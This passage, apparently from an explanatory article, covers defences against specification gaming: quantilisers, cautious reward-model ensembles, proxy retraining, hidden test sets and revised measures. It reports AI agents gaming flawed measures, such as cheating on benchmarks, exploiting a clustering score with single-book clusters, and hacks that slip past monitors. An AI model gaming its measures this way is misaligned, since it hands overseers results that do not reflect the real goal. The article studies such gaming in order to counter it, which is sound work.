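Limiting best-of-n to 100 candidates gives the same protection, because 100 draws can make any candidate at most 100 times as likely to win. But the quantiliser's choice scores slightly higher on the proxy, averaging the 99.5th percentile compared with the 99.0th for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy.

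The guarantee is weaker the more often the trusted process cheats. Even the model that cheated least on Gray Swan's list did so in 0.8% of runs. If every cheat scored at the top, a quantiliser that picked from the top tenth of that model's attempts would choose a cheat 8% of the time, and one that picked from the top 1% would do so 80% of the time.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If harm requires three particular choices in a row and an agent quantilises each one at 10%, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. Research agents make hundreds of choices in a run. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilising over complete solutions would avoid the multiplication, but the agent would have to produce many complete solutions and then choose randomly among the high-scoring ones instead of taking the best.

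Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simple simulations with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned rewards for leaning forward instead of hopping along. Carey trained quantilisers to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They did better on the real goal than pure optimisers in all three simulations. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two simulations.

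Carey also worked out when the guarantee is useful. Call the difference between the true reward and the proxy the hidden part. If the hidden part can never be positive, and the demonstrations lose at most k on it on average, then a quantiliser's expected true reward is at least

(its average proxy reward) − k/q.

With k = 0.5, a quantiliser that averages 12 on the proxy at q = 0.1 is guaranteed at least 7 on the real goal. If lowering q to 0.01 raises the proxy average to 15, the guarantee drops to −35. A lower q therefore improves the proxy score but can make the worst case far worse. If the hidden part has no upper limit, quantilisation guarantees nothing. The method nevertheless did best with the hopping robot, where it had no guarantee, and less well in a pinball game where it had one.

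Nobody has a general rule for choosing q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists how to adjust the threshold automatically as an open question. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the approach risky because adjusting the threshold seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise. Quantilisation is a reasonable precaution for a single important choice, but it doesn't improve the proxy.

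### Cautious use of several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not, so developers can train several and use their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. Suppose three models score one answer 8, 8 and 8, and another 14, 9 and 4. The second answer has the higher average, but the first has the higher minimum. Using the lowest score penalises disagreement between the models, which is a sign that the answer is unlike those they were trained on.

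Averaging reward models helps less when their errors are shared. In the normal model with equal variances, using a single reward model to choose the best of 1,000 candidates gives an expected true value of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for a perfect measure. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 2.96. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the figure is only 2.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would reach only 2.65.

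Reward models trained on similar data probably make many of the same errors, so using more varied sources of judgement should help more than adding copies of the same one.

Li and colleagues' benchmark-writing loop used a veto of this kind. Five AI judges each checked a different quality, such as correctness or whether the tasks were feasible, and a version that failed any check could not become the basis for the next. In one run, the fifth version scored 47.4, better than any earlier version (lower is better), but failed on feasibility. The loop returned to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached a still better score of 43.5 with all five checks passed. However, all five judges were the same model as the agent that wrote the benchmark, so a flaw that this model tends to overlook could have passed every check.

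The lowest-score veto also rejects good work, because the models may disagree about an excellent but unfamiliar answer as much as they do about a fake. Where real progress depends on unusual solutions, a cautious ensemble can replace the stall with a search plateau.

### Retraining the proxy

Optimisation leads to candidates unlike those that the proxy learned from. Developers can collect some of these new candidates, have people or a slower test judge them, and retrain the proxy on the results:

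1. Optimise until the held-out gains shrink.
2. Label a sample of what the optimiser now produces, including the top scorers.
3. Retrain the proxy on the old and new labels together.
4. Test it on fresh candidates, then resume.

Which candidates are labelled matters more than how many. If a fault affects one candidate in 100,000 and gives it the highest score, a random sample of 2,000 has only a 2% chance of including an example. A search through a million candidates would put about ten faulty ones at the top of the ranking, so labelling the top 20 would almost certainly reveal the fault. Labelling more random candidates helps much less, as the bound from Aouad and colleagues implies.

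The old labels are still useful because a proxy trained only on recent top scorers might lose its ability to detect ordinary bad answers, and the optimiser could start producing them again.

Retraining the proxy can restore progress because it corrects how the proxy ranks the candidates the optimiser is now producing. The experiments with refined rubrics support this, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on regular revision. The theorem's support holds only if the revisions keep up with the optimiser, though, and an agent that tests 150 methods in two days may produce candidates faster than people can label them.

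### Limiting feedback from the test set

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit how much information an optimisation loop gets from held-out scores. The strictest policy is to withhold those scores until the end. Zou and colleagues showed their agents only validation scores and ran the test once, on the final choice.

Withholding the score on the real goal need not prevent progress. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose a research agent's next experiment. Its reward was the improvement in an easy-to-compute proxy score. A separate *gold* evaluation judged only the final submission, and no agent saw its result during the research. Training on the proxy improved the gold results in all four settings, which included finding formulas that fit data and designing neural networks. These results don't show how much further the training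 could go before a stall.

If held-out scores are hidden from a loop until the last day, the loop wastes any time after a stall begins. Amazon's puzzle-solving loop changed course only because it had access to the leaderboard. A compromise is to use two held-out sets, one for occasional checks during the search and another for a single test at the end. Splitting the data in half makes each score about 1.4 times as noisy, so this works best where test data are plentiful.

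### Changing the measure

A more cautious search cannot fix a measure that omits something important. Amazon's second system sorted books into nested clusters, and its main score was the average similarity of the books within each cluster. The agent raised this score by allowing more clusters, until the deepest ones contained single books and were useless for browsing. The engineers restricted that option and added scores for genre and cluster size.

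This stopped the exploit but revealed a conflict between the three targets. In more than 150 experiments, the agent found no version that met them all. The engineers took this as evidence that better tuning would not remove the trade-off, so they solved the problem with a separate step that ran after the model. The agent could not have done this because it could change only the model.

Anthropic's researchers used several benchmarks for each problem. Adding measures in this way makes the search harder, which is appropriate when earlier gains did not reflect the real goal. But if the target combines too many demands, the search may be unable to make any progress. People then have to decide which demands matter most, and Chandran and colleagues found that their agents never questioned the measure themselves.

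### The objection that every new measure is another proxy

A retrained reward model, an extra benchmark and an outside judge are all still proxies, so an optimiser can exploit them too. After Poolside removed the change history from its test environments, for example, its reviewers found more hacks, including some that fixing the benchmark alone could not prevent.

Any automated measure will be imperfect unless a program can check the goal itself, as with a mathematical proof. But a proxy only needs to rank candidates correctly over the next stretch of the search. Once it stops doing so, people can replace it and keep the progress made so far. Amazon's puzzle-solving loop improved a little more after a change in how it used its development score, even though the new rule was also imperfect.

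A crude measure that nobody is optimising can also reveal a stall, as the federal reading test did in Kentucky. At each stage, people need at least one measure that the search hasn't yet optimised, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

Relying on additional measures works least well when they run out or all have the same flaw. Suppose a monitor misses 27% of hacks. If a second monitor independently misses the same share, a hack has about a 7% chance of escaping both, but if the second is a copy of the first, that chance may still be close to 27%. A new measure is therefore most useful when it comes from a different source, such as a physical experiment, a later outcome or an expert who hasn't seen the score. These are usually slow and expensive. When another check costs more than the remaining improvement could be worth, it makes sense to stop.
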